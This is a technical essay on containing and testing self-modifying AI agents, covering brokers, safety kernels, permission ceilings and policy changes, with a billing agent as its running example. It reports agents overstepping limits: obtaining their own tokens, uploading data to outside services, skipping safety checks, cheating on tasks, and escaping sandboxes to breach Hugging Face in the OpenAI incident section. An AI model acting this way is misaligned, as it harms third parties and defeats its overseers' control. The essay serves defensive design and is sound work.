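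The other fault appeared during development for OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer inside a virtual machine. Resetting a machine gave it a new network address, but the working phase of the test kept using the old one. When several tests ran in parallel, an agent could act on a machine that belonged to another test, even though each virtual machine was intact. The team fixed this by publishing and verifying the new address after every reset, and the observed errors stopped. However, checking an address does not block a connection to the wrong machine. If a later bug supplied an old address again, only a separate network or a different access key for each test would stop the agent from using it.

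One fault came from a folder the test inherited from its surroundings, and the other from an inherited address. For the billing agent, an inherited home directory might contain the payment key, and an old address might lead to the live database. A tester can look for such faults by placing harmless marker files outside the copy and checking whether a test program can read or change them.

### Isolation and realism

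The more completely a tester isolates the copy, the less it resembles the setting in which the candidate will work. A simulated payment provider would reveal the repeated refund only if its designer thought to make it delay or lose some confirmations. Cai and colleagues accept a similar limitation in MOSS, whose trial sandboxes lack users' stored data and live traffic. A candidate that passes may still perform worse in real use, so MOSS needs a way to restore the previous version.

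A more faithful copy can reveal more faults, but it exposes more private data. The candidate may print a customer's details in a transcript, or send them elsewhere if it has network access. Even a copy without customer data can give away information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* that it asked a sandboxed agent to investigate its surroundings, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred an operator's full name.

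The tester can make a separate choice for each part of the copy. The table gives one possible arrangement for the billing agent.

| Part of the agent's surroundings | What the copy contains | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's code | The exact build that would go live | Faults that depend on the live computer's settings |
| Customer database | Real structure, with invented names and account numbers | Errors caused by unusual real entries |
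| Agent's notes | A selection without private messages | Faults that appear only after months of accumulated notes |
| Payment key | A stand-in accepted only by the simulator | Differences in how the real provider applies spending limits |
| Payment provider | A simulator with late, missing and repeated confirmations | Behaviour that the simulator's designer did not expect |

Replacing names does not always protect customers, because a rare combination of payments and dates may still identify someone. It can also cause the test to miss a fault by removing what triggers it, such as an accented letter that the new tool cannot process. The firm could test every candidate on invented data first, and use the altered customer records only for those that pass. Fewer candidates would then have access to data derived from real people, although a useful candidate might fail the first stage because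 the invented data was unrealistic.

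## Credentials and live outside systems

Testing a copy of the billing agent can lose the firm money if the copy contains a working payment key and can reach the payment provider. The provider pays the copy's valid requests because nothing in them marks them as tests. This can happen even if the tester copies the agent's files, memory and running programs perfectly, runs the candidate in its own virtual machine, and deletes the machine afterwards.

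Restoring a saved copy can add to the damage. If the tester restores a state saved just before a refund, the notes still list the refund as outstanding, and the next candidate pays it again.

Tests against a simulated provider need no real key, but they can miss faults, and the promoted version will still have to make real payments. The owner needs a way to let an agent use a key without giving the agent the key, for realistic tests and for live work.

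### One request through a broker

A broker is a service outside the agent that checks each request and carries out only the permitted ones. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, put the broker, which they call the supervisor, in a different virtual machine from the agent. The owner gives the supervisor the real credentials and a policy listing the services the agent may contact. The agent gets fake credentials. If the billing candidate ran under Airlock, its refund request would take this route:

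1. The candidate's payment tool builds an ordinary request to the provider and puts the fake key in it.
2. The candidate's virtual machine has no network connection of its own, so the request goes to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of request with the owner's policy, and refuses anything the policy does not allow.
4. If the request passes, the supervisor opens a connection to the provider, replaces the fake key with the real one and sends the request.
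5. The supervisor relays the provider's reply to the candidate.

The real key never enters the candidate's virtual machine, so the candidate cannot print it in a debugging log as it did in the careless test. This holds even if the candidate escapes its sandbox and takes over the virtual machine's kernel. Airlock relies on a feature of Arm's processor designs that keeps each virtual machine's memory private, even from the host computer. If the candidate found another route to the network, it still would not have the owner's keys.

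The trusted base is still fairly large. It includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, which has its own Linux kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues also acknowledge leaks that the design doesn't prevent. A service might repeat the request's headers in its reply, and the supervisor would then pass the real key back to the agent. A program in the agent's machine might signal to one on the host through timing or shared hardware.

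A more important limit for the billing agent is that Airlock does not check whether a permitted request is sensible. All five refunds go to an approved provider and use an approved type of request, so the supervisor would add the real key to each one. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of authorised services from their guarantees.

The tests of Airlock used an emulator and a small computer that imitated the missing hardware, because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available at the time. On 12 agent tasks, with six runs of each, the average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The increase was small because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the language model. These runs measured speed, not resistance to attack, so the case for Airlock's security rests on its design.

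Microsoft says it adopted a narrower kind of stand-in for credentials in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test with no attacker, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens in its own files. Microsoft then moved the agent's tools into a separate virtual machine and gave them "handles" in place of credentials. Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use, and a proxy outside the virtual machine exchanges it for a short-lived credential.

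A broker protects only the secrets it holds. Microsoft's agent found a credential in a customer's code, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. If a tester copied that memory, every candidate tested on the copy would have the credential. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it, but such a filter can remove only the secrets it recognises.

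### Agents with no standing credentials

Airlock's policy specifies which services an agent may contact. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose a broker that also checks whether there is a good reason for a particular action at that moment. Their agents have no standing credentials, which work at any time without fresh approval. An agent can only propose a change, and the broker makes it.

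Their worked example is an agent that wants to open a port in a firewall during an outage. Software turns the proposal into a contract, which names the firewall, the port and the way to reverse the change. It then collects evidence, such as the current settings and the incident ticket, and computes a hash of it. The contract receives a score for its possible consequences,

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU,

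where B is the number of systems affected, P the extra privileges involved, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of undoing the change and U the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers choose the weights by replaying past incidents. The firewall change scores 8.5, which puts it in a class that needs approval from several automated validators and from people. Restarting a minor service might need only a policy check, while no agent may delete audit logs.

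If the proposal passes, the system issues a signed certificate for that contract and evidence. The broker checks the certificate again immediately before acting, because circumstances may have changed since the approval. It requires that

e = e₀ and t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂,

where *e* is a counter value written in the certificate, *e₀* is the counter's current value, *t* is the present time, and *t₁* and *t₂* are the limits of the certificate's validity. An administrator who raises the counter therefore cancels every certificate that the broker has not yet used. The broker also refuses if the policy has changed or if the firewall no longer matches the evidence.

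These checks suit the billing agent better than a list of permitted services, since a contract can name one customer, one order and an amount of 15 units. They might still miss the repeated refund, because He and Yu do not list a check for whether the broker has already used the certificate. Within the time limit, only the comparison with current conditions could stop a second refund, and the provider's records may not show the first one until it is confirmed. The firm would need to add a rule that each certificate works only once.

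He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 proposals labelled by three engineers, running the full set five times for 2,500 attempts. The prototype reduced the number of actions needing human approval by 68.2%, compared with sending everything to a person, and had an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%. If that is a share of all attempts, there were ten unsafe admissions, which could be the same two proposals getting through in all five runs. The prototype ran on one workstation with simulated targets, and He and Yu call the results preliminary. An error rate of 0.4% would also be high for a payment system.

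The arrangement depends on the outside system accepting changes only from the broker. This is hard to maintain. Microsoft reports that it recently closed a gap that let its agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool.

### Limits on a permitted request

Several ordinary measures reduce the harm from a request that the broker wrongly allows. A test account is an account at the real provider that moves no real money. A short-lived token stops working after a set time. A separate budget caps what the candidate can spend, regardless of the live version's limit. The table shows how each would affect the billing candidate, which tries a refund of 15 units up to five times.

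| Measure | Effect on the repeated refund | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | All five payments go through, but no real money moves | The test service may confirm payments faster than the live one, which would hide the fault |
| Token that expires after ten minutes | All five go through if the tool retries within ten minutes | Anything the candidate does before the token expires |
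| Test budget of 20 units | The first goes through; the second fails because it would bring the total to 30 | One real payment of 15 units |
| Permission for one refund on one order | The first goes through and the rest fail | A refund that had the wrong amount or customer from the start |

Short-lived tokens are popular but do almost nothing here, because they mainly limit what someone can do with a leaked token later. A test account is the safest of the four options, so it would be sensible to start there and allow a small real budget only for candidates that pass.

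A budget must also count payments whose outcome is unknown. If the billing firm subtracted only confirmed payments, each retry would still have the full 20 units available because confirmations arrive late. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running self-evolving agents. Before sending a request, the software reserves the largest possible cost. If the outcome remains unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reservation. Under that rule, the first refund uses 15 of the 20 units whether or not the provider has confirmed it. The owner must also count spending across all copies, since three candidates with separate budgets of 20 units could spend 60.

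None of this helps if the candidate can get something more powerful to act for it. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged service that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose the candidate has no payment key but can write to notes that the live version reads. It writes that a customer is owed 15 units, and the live version reads this and pays the customer with its own key. As in the earlier installation script case, both have stayed within their direct permissions, but the candidate has in effect made a payment.

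The usual remedy is to send the requester's permissions with the request. The deputy should then take only actions that both it and the requester are permitted to take. A candidate under test is not permitted to make live payments, so the deputy should not make them on its behalf. Microsoft applies a similar rule when several people share one agent, so that people with few permissions cannot use the agent's permissions to exceed their own.

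A line in a notes file does not reliably show who wrote it, so Microsoft also uses each person's role to decide which memory that person can read or change. It is simpler to prevent a candidate from writing to anything the live version reads.

### Effects that nobody can undo

A firewall change may be reversible, but a payment, an email or a published file often isn't. People can sometimes compensate, for example by asking a customer to return the money, but this is a new action that can also fail. He and Yu's revocation counter can cancel an approval only before the broker uses it. After that, the system can record the problem and help people respond.

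The most awkward moment for the agent is between sending a request and learning its result. The billing tool wrongly treats a missing reply as a failure. Zhang's software instead records what it is about to do, sends the request, and then records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. It records a missing reply as unknown and does not automatically resend the request. If the provider can issue a receipt, the owner can install a routine that looks it up. The billing customer would then receive 15 units once, although a person might have to resolve an unconfirmed payment.

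Zhang tested this by crashing the program at six points around an outside request, using a local stand-in for the provider. In all six cases, restarting the program never sent the request more than once.

An operation can be retried safely if the provider supports it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a worker that attaches an identity to an operation before the operation starts. If the worker fails, its replacement retries with the same identity. The outside service must then return the earlier result, end in the same state as before, or require someone to reconcile the two attempts. With a payment provider that supports this, the candidate's five attempts would all carry the same identity and produce one payment. The broker should attach the identity, because the candidate's tool is the code under test.

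Backups make some damage reversible, but only if the agent can't reach them. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data. The billing agent's database key should therefore grant no permissions on backups.

An agent with correct credentials can also take an irreversible action through a permitted route for a bad reason. Microsoft told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent found a similar case in its memory, in which shutting down the machine had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown.

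Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change and blocks all deletions. It is building a separate guard to let low-risk changes through, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it, but describes this as the least settled part of its design. I think a candidate's first tests should use the current, stricter rule, because there is little history from which to judge the candidate's evidence.

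### What an agent can see, do and send

A self-modifying agent poses a particular problem for brokers because it keeps writing new tools. If its owner treats a tool's presence in the agent's list as permission to use it, the agent gains authority with every tool it writes. Zhang's Agent libOS avoids this by separating the actions shown to the model, the operations it may carry out, and the places its data may go. Adding a tool changes the actions shown to the model but does not by itself widen the agent's permissions over existing resources or the routes open to its data.

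An operation goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

allowed = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ checked route.

An agent can issue a refund only if the process making the request is still running and holds a capability, which is a permission for this kind of operation on this resource. The refund must fall under any ceiling the owner has set for the current task, a fixed policy or a person must approve it, and enough budget must remain. The request must also go through the built-in routine that applies these checks. Every condition must be met, so an agent with no capability for refunds cannot issue one even if a person approves it.

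Separate rules apply to data. Labels on each item record how sensitive it is, whom it concerns and how far the owner can trust it. If the agent combines several items, the result takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among them. The owner keeps a register of destinations and the most sensitive data that each may receive. In some cases a person can release data more sensitive than the register allows, but each release covers one exact item and works once.

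Another of Microsoft's incidents shows why permission to act is not enough. Its agent needed to read the text in a screenshot but had no tool for this, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the image. The image came from a test, but the agent could have uploaded a customer's data in the same way. Under Zhang's rules, a destination missing from the register may receive only data of normal sensitivity. This would block the upload of a sensitive screenshot if someone had labelled it correctly.

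Zhang tested the design with 33 tasks involving files, commands, outside services, new tools and copies of agents. Each task listed the effects that should and should not happen. A script, not a language model, carried out the steps. Agent libOS completed every task and produced 119 effects, none of them unauthorised. Zhang then ran the same scripts on three deliberately simple alternatives and on versions of Agent libOS with one protection removed.

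| Set-up | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects produced | Allowed actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools with a simple wrapper | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Rules that block whole categories of tool | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS without separate memory areas | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Agent libOS without narrower permissions for copies | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
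| Agent libOS without approval in the built-in routines | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |

The figure of 0 out of 119 counts effects that took place, so it doesn't show how many forbidden attempts the software blocked. The alternatives let 20 through, which confirms that the scripts did contain forbidden steps. Removing the approval check produced no unauthorised effects, so these tasks give no evidence that the check prevents any. A script tries only the routes its author thought of, and an agent may find others.

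Zhang also ran a real model 12 times on four kinds of task, and every run passed the safety checks and completed the work. One task, similar to the billing example, required the agent to ignore an instruction planted by a customer and issue a single partial refund, with a label that would expose any repeat. The customer portal was synthetic, and only three of the runs used it. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and a small set of tasks.

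Agent libOS also runs as an ordinary program on the host. Zhang says an agent with permission to run other programs may be able to act outside the routes Agent libOS checks, and recommends a container or virtual machine where that matters. An owner could use both Agent libOS's rules and Airlock's separate machine, since they serve different purposes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what they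 could do.

The agents in OpenAI's set-up worked in separate sandboxes and were supposed to have no internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal package server. They could write to this server, and it could connect to the internet to fetch packages. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and found ways to make it send requests to other sites on their behalf. The set-up lacked a boundary at the server, which had become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access for others who lack it.

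The first message appeared on 12 May, during a training run. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the internet access later that month, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Staff rebuilt the service, erasing the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained the message board and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

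On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed online. The next day, agents were running commands on the company's servers, and they then collected credentials for its internal systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to the intrusion a day later. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

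Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI chose the period and provided the access, but the three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

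The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the hidden string by cheating. Some had read that the public version of the test also checks how an agent obtained the string, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version did not include. Some agents also noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued. An instruction to stay within the task would therefore have been a weak substitute for a closed network.

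OpenAI's remedies include more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists regular automated security testing, which seems especially useful because the agents regained access within days of a repair that staff considered sufficient to restart the tests.

OpenAI was measuring its models' abilities, not deciding whether to promote versions that the agents had written of themselves. A break-out was also more likely than in most candidate tests, because the task was to exploit software and the model was good at it. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often a billing candidate would try to escape. Microsoft's agent did show some of the same behavior during ordinary maintenance work, when it acquired its own token and sent an image to an outside service,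 but Microsoft doesn't report how often this happened.

The faults in the test set-up carry over more directly, because they don't depend on who wrote the agent's code. An owner who runs several candidates at once may well give them a shared package server. The server should be read-only for the candidates and have no internet connection while they run. A candidate that needs a package the server lacks will then fail its test, and a person will have to add the package and rerun the test.

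The incident also shows why a credential broker cannot replace network limits. The agents entered Hugging Face with keys OpenAI had never given them, so keeping OpenAI's own keys in a broker would not have stopped them. The broker has to be the candidate's only connection to outside systems and block every destination the owner has not approved.

The choice of tasks also matters. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI concludes that agents which rarely gave up moved on to riskier methods as they kept working. An owner can remove some of the pressure to use such methods by checking that each task has a solution, limiting the time spent on it, and letting a candidate stop when it reports that it could not finish.

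## The root policy and how it may change

The broker in the billing example blocks a payment of 150 units only while its rules set the limit at 20. If a candidate can change that limit, or the program that reads it, it can get the broker to make the payment with the real key. The root policy therefore needs its own protection, and so does the procedure for changing it, since the owner will sometimes want a different limit.

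### Where a rule takes effect

The firm could write in the agent's instructions that a person must approve any payment above 20 units. The model would receive this rule on every call, but the rule would work only if the model followed it. A customer's email might mislead the model into treating a payment as already approved. A candidate that shortens old text to save space might also delete the rule.

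Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. In 349 of 447 decisions about dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files, the models allowed the operation. That figure overstates how often the models broke the instruction, because Jing's headline count treats a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone may approve its own request. But one model did treat the words "please execute this" as approval.

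A file that the agent can read but not write is safer. The operating system blocks any edit to the figure, but a program still has to read the figure and act on it. If that program is the candidate's new payment tool, it may look in the wrong folder or leave out the comparison. The agent could then pay out 150 while the file still contains the number 20. A check inside the agent's own process is weak for the same reason. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) notes that a Python program can replace one of its own modules while running.

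The firm could instead have a separate process hold the payment key and compare each payment with the limit. The candidate then cannot alter the comparison, but the rule can still fail. The candidate may find an old key in its notes and pay the provider directly. The process may check the amount the candidate reports while the provider pays a different one. Even if the process works perfectly, it may still let the repeated refund through.

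Human approval is another weak point. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under policies they had written themselves. According to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), someone whose only job is to answer permission requests can also rewrite the owner's rules through updates attached to the answers.

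### A kernel that the agent cannot run without

Dobrin and Chmiel's safety kernel is an ordinary program, not an operating system kernel. It runs in its own process and checks every consequential action before it takes effect. The agent can send the kernel requests but cannot change its code, settings or stored rules.

If the billing agent ran under this kernel, a request to pay 150 units would have to pass four checkpoints, any of which could refuse it. A web server at the edge of the network catches requests that bypass the application, and a layer inside the application catches requests to protected functions. A hook checks each tool when the agent calls it. A client library blocks requests when the kernel has stopped responding. The software will not build if any checkpoint is missing. The kernel keeps a signed log of the actions it allows.

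This arrangement differs from the Authorization Fabric, a design from a Microsoft community blog that Dobrin and Chmiel discuss. In that design, a separate service decides whether an action is allowed, but the agent's own software has to call the service and follow its decision. A billing candidate whose new payment tool left out the call would therefore pay without any check, even though the candidate could not modify the service.

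A request counts as refused if it gets no answer or if the answer lacks a valid signature. The agent will not start unless it can reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if it loses contact for longer than a set time, so disabling the kernel disables the agent. However, a kernel crash also halts every refund, and Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that an attacker could cause such an outage by overloading the kernel.

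They also used a program called Kani to prove that one function, which decides whether to proceed after the kernel has been failing, returns the right result for all 12 combinations of its inputs. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover signing permissions or evaluating the policy, which they only tested. The function is also part of the client library, which is on the agent's side of the boundary. If a candidate could replace that library, the owner would have to rely on the checkpoints outside the agent.

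To test the whole arrangement, Dobrin and Chmiel built an adversary that tried to escape by modifying itself, and ran it on a replica of a production system. Of its 1,000 attempted modifications, 704 targeted the safety-critical core, which includes the policy, the kernel and the list of permitted network destinations. The kernel blocked all 704 and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. When the operator set the permitted level of autonomy to zero, the kernel blocked another 300 modifications, including 91 harmless ones.

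These results are good evidence that the kernel rejects the attacks its developers anticipated. Dobrin and Chmiel both work for ARYA Labs, which develops the kernel, and no outside team had attacked a live deployment. The system tested was a deterministic "world model" that modifies its own components, so the results may not carry over to an agent built on a language model. Dobrin and Chmiel also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key. They recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that the modifications it allowed took effect.

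The kernel does not yet have a detailed policy on which self-modifications to allow. It protects its own core, but the billing agent's payment tool would presumably be outside it, so the agent could install the faulty tool. The kernel would then check only the payments the tool requested.

### A ceiling that the agent cannot raise

A limit on payments must remain valid as the agent changes. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) mathematically model a grant, the set of permissions a user gives an agent. The grant fixes an effect ceiling, B, which contains every protected effect the agent may ever cause under that grant. For the billing agent, B might contain refunds of up to 20 units and edits to the firm's code.

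The permissions in force at time *t*, written P(t), may be smaller than B. If Q(t) is a proposed set of permissions, a monitor outside the agent sets

P(t) = Q(t) ∩ B.

Suppose the billing agent starts with refunds of up to 5 units. After a month without errors, its software proposes a limit of 15, and the monitor accepts the good record as evidence. If the software later proposes 50, the intersection with B reduces the limit to 20. Permissions can shrink at any time, but they can grow only with the kind of evidence the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

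A good record is weak evidence of security, because the agent may be able to produce one by handling only easy refunds. Against a hostile agent, the owner can rely on the limit of 20 but not on the starting limit of 5. To guarantee a lower limit, the owner would have to require evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as a person's signature.

The monitor has to decide before an action runs, so it works from a request. Let Req(a) be the set of effects that the monitor has checked for action *a*, and let Eff(S, a) be the set that the action actually causes when the agent is in state *S*. Zhang and Zhang require that

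Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).

The monitor admits the action only if Req(a) lies within P(t), which itself lies within B. Therefore

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B.

This chain gives the paper's theorem that every protected effect falls within a ceiling that a user issued, however the agent changes. The theorem has four premises, and a fault at the billing firm could make any of them false.

| Premise | How it could fail at the billing firm |
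|---|---|
| Every protected effect passes through the monitor | The candidate finds an old key and pays the provider directly |
| An action's effects lie within the request that the monitor checked | The monitor checks a refund of 15 units, but the tool converts the amount to cents twice and pays 1,500 |
| All active and delegated permissions lie within a user's ceiling | The agent starts a helper that inherits an administrator's account |
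| The agent cannot alter the monitor | The agent repairs the monitor's routine for reading amounts and introduces a fault |

Zhang and Zhang show how a hidden tool change can make a request's effect differ from what the monitor approved. In their example, an agent may edit code and run local tests but not use the network. Its harness loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent then sends its test output to a remote server. The monitor still classifies each test as local and admits it, so 100 tests would produce 100 forbidden transmissions. Strengthening the other premises would not help, because the monitor is correctly applying its rules to an outdated description of the agent.

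Even when all four premises hold, the basic theorem does not rule out the repeated refund. The full model can prevent it because it adds a cap on the number of protected actions.

The grant also lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, a list Zhang and Zhang call a transition envelope. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's permissions are still below the ceiling. The billing firm could let its grant stay in force after new notes and small bug fixes but not after the addition of a new payment tool. Promoting the candidate would then suspend the grant until the owner renewed it. This would give someone a reason to look at the retry code, but they might still miss the fault.

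A change to the monitor itself is harder to handle, because the theorem holds only if the monitor works. Suppose the agent's repair makes the monitor read "2,000" as 2. The ceiling is still 20 units, but the monitor will admit a payment of 2,000. One of the theorem's premises no longer holds, so the theorem cannot show that the repair is safe. Zhang and Zhang therefore want the agent to stop when its enforcement changes, and want a higher authority outside the agent's control to make the update.

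People can also change enforcement by accident. When Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote their kernel in another programming language, the two versions matched on 1,000 test requests. But the first full daily comparison after deployment found nine differences that a sampled check had missed, and some affected decisions. An owner who replaces a monitor should therefore run the old and new versions side by side for a while, even if the written rules haven't changed.

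Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often real agents outgrow their grants. They also offer no general method for choosing the ceiling, and their theorem holds for a ceiling of 1,000 units as well as for one of 20.

### Tightening and loosening

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) separates the authority to change a policy from the authority to decide under the current one. For example, permission to approve a single payment of 150 units does not let a clerk raise the limit to 150. An agent that improves its own policy needs some authority to change it, and the owner has to decide how much.

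One answer is to let the agent tighten its own policy but require a person to accept any loosening. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a system that works this way. It compares the current and proposed policies to determine whether a change tightens or loosens, and ignores what the proposer claims. For the billing agent, let A(p) be the set of payments that can go ahead without a person under policy *p*. A new policy *q* tightens *p* if A(q) is a proper subset of A(p), and loosens *p* if A(q) contains any payment that A(p) does not.

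Suppose the agent proposes lowering the limit from 20 units to 10. A payment of 15 would now need approval, and every payment that needed approval before still would. This tightens the policy, so the change may take effect automatically after passing the tests. If the agent proposes raising the limit to 50, a payment of 30 would no longer need approval. This loosens the policy, so a person has to accept the change. A proposal that raises the limit to 50 for regular customers but lowers it to zero for new ones also counts as loosening, because some payments would no longer need approval.

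The comparison has to account for what the rule means, because a smaller number is not always stricter. Lowering the number of people who must approve a payment loosens the policy. Deleting a restriction can also loosen it. In Dobrin and Chmiel's system, an empty list of patterns for a path allows everything on that path.

In Soni's demonstration, the system scored actions for risk and novelty and issued a notice when a score reached 0.80. After some near misses, it proposed lowering the cutoff to 0.59 so that more actions would trigger a notice. The proposal passed its tests, and the system adopted it without human involvement. The tests replay recorded attacks and compare missed detections and false alarms under the old and new rules. The proposer must also predict the effect of its change, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

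The part of Antahkarana that proposes changes can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so it cannot propose changes to the tests or to the program that compares policies. This is a better safeguard than a separate check for forbidden edits, because a check could miss one. The evidence is limited. Soni ran all the tests, and the exhaustive check of the path from decision to action covered 291 states of a simplified model that leaves out the risk scoring.

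Soni argues that an unattended system of this kind can only become more cautious, but caution can be harmful. Suppose the billing firm makes 200 refunds a day, of which 20 are above 20 units and another 60 are between 10 and 20. One person can check 60 refunds a day. Lowering the limit for checks from 20 units to 10 raises the number of refunds to check from 20 a day to 80, which is 20 more than the person can handle. After five days, 100 customers are waiting for their money. The person may also start approving refunds without reading them, which would make the stricter rule less safe than the old one.

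A series of small tightenings could reduce the limit to zero without anyone choosing that result, and a person would then have to loosen it. An attacker who could stage near misses might cause this deliberately. A stricter rule can also block a protective action. For example, if the agent responds to a leak by blocking all outgoing requests, it may be unable to cancel a duplicate payment or alert the owner.

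The test for false alarms would catch some of these changes if the recorded cases include enough ordinary work. But a malfunction can look like strictness. Jing found a programming error that made the software refuse every request of certain kinds, so the software looked safer in the overall results. Only tests that tried to carry out the actions revealed the error.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar division for organisations. Loosening a policy needs two signatures in advance, while tightening it takes effect at once and the organisation tracks how the change affects availability. To undo a faulty policy, the organisation publishes the old rules under a new version number and revokes the permissions issued under the faulty one. It never reactivates the old number, because that could make revoked permissions valid again. The billing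 firm could also let an automatic tightening expire after a day unless a person confirms it. This would limit the queue, but it could remove a necessary restriction when nobody was available to confirm it.

### Ouroboros's guardrails

Ouroboros, the agent that rewrote itself while talking with the public, combines several of these methods. Razzhigaev and colleagues keep the files the agent can change separate from the launcher and supervisor that start and stop it. The table lists the main controls on its authority.

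| Guardrail | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime mode | The owner chooses *light*, which blocks edits to the agent's own code; *advanced*, which allows ordinary edits but protects governance files; or *pro*, which also allows reviewed edits to protected files | In *pro*, much depends on the quality of the review |
| Constitution | The harness reads this document from disk on every pass through a task, keeps all of it in the model's context, and blocks ordinary attempts to write to it | The model may misread or disregard it |
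| Spending cap | A limit outside the agent, which the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise | Harmful actions that cost little |
| Operator channel | The operator uses a private, authenticated channel to assign tasks, choose models and set budgets; public messages cannot directly trigger code changes, restarts or shell commands | Misuse by someone with access to the channel |
| Stop command | The supervisor reads the command /panic before the agent can process it, and ends all the agent's processes | Effects that have already reached outside systems |
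| Model choice | The system treats a change of model as a change of configuration, which it records for audit | How the new model will behave |

The constitution has a core of five principles that the agent may not delete or demote. The first requires the agent to act on its own initiative but keeps shutdown, rollback and replacement under the operator's authority. Another requires that changes to the agent pass review by several models and that the plan be reviewed before anyone changes the limits of that review. The constitution also forbids using any code, prompt or constitutional argument to delay the stop command.

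The constitution works as an instruction only if the model obeys it. Guards also protect the constitution file, but they cover "ordinary write tools", so an owner would also need to check whether the agent could reach the file through a program started from a shell. The spending cap and the stop command are stronger because they work outside the agent. They would still work if the agent misread every principle, although the stop command helps only if someone notices the trouble and uses it.

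Model choice is an unusual permission because it can change how the agent uses its other permissions. If the billing agent switches to another model, it keeps the same tools, payment key and limit of 20 units, but the new model may be better at finding an old key or more willing to follow an instruction in a customer's email. Razzhigaev and colleagues also warn that a switch can multiply costs while the agent looks the same to its users. They record the choice of model with each reviewed change. Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope could go further by suspending the grant until the owner accepts the new model.

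Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded case in which the agent resisted shutdown. In one incident, a mass deletion left the agent's working copy of its code almost empty, and a rescue routine started before an operator reset the system. They conclude that the agent may develop its own recovery routines, but the supervisor must keep the power to halt, replace or restore it. The absence of resistance is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single line of development, and the deployment was not designed to test whether the agent would resist.

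### Written rules and effective rules

Jing's experiments directly measure how far a written policy differs from its effect. The system has a policy gate that checks proposed actions, an executor that runs the approved ones, and an operating-system sandbox that limits what the executor can do. Jing took 94 commands that the policy should deny, many disguised with devices such as alternative file paths, and ran them through the real sandbox on a relocated copy of the system.

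| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| The tool or command shell refused | 57 |
| The approval step refused | 4 |
| The agent itself refused | 5 |
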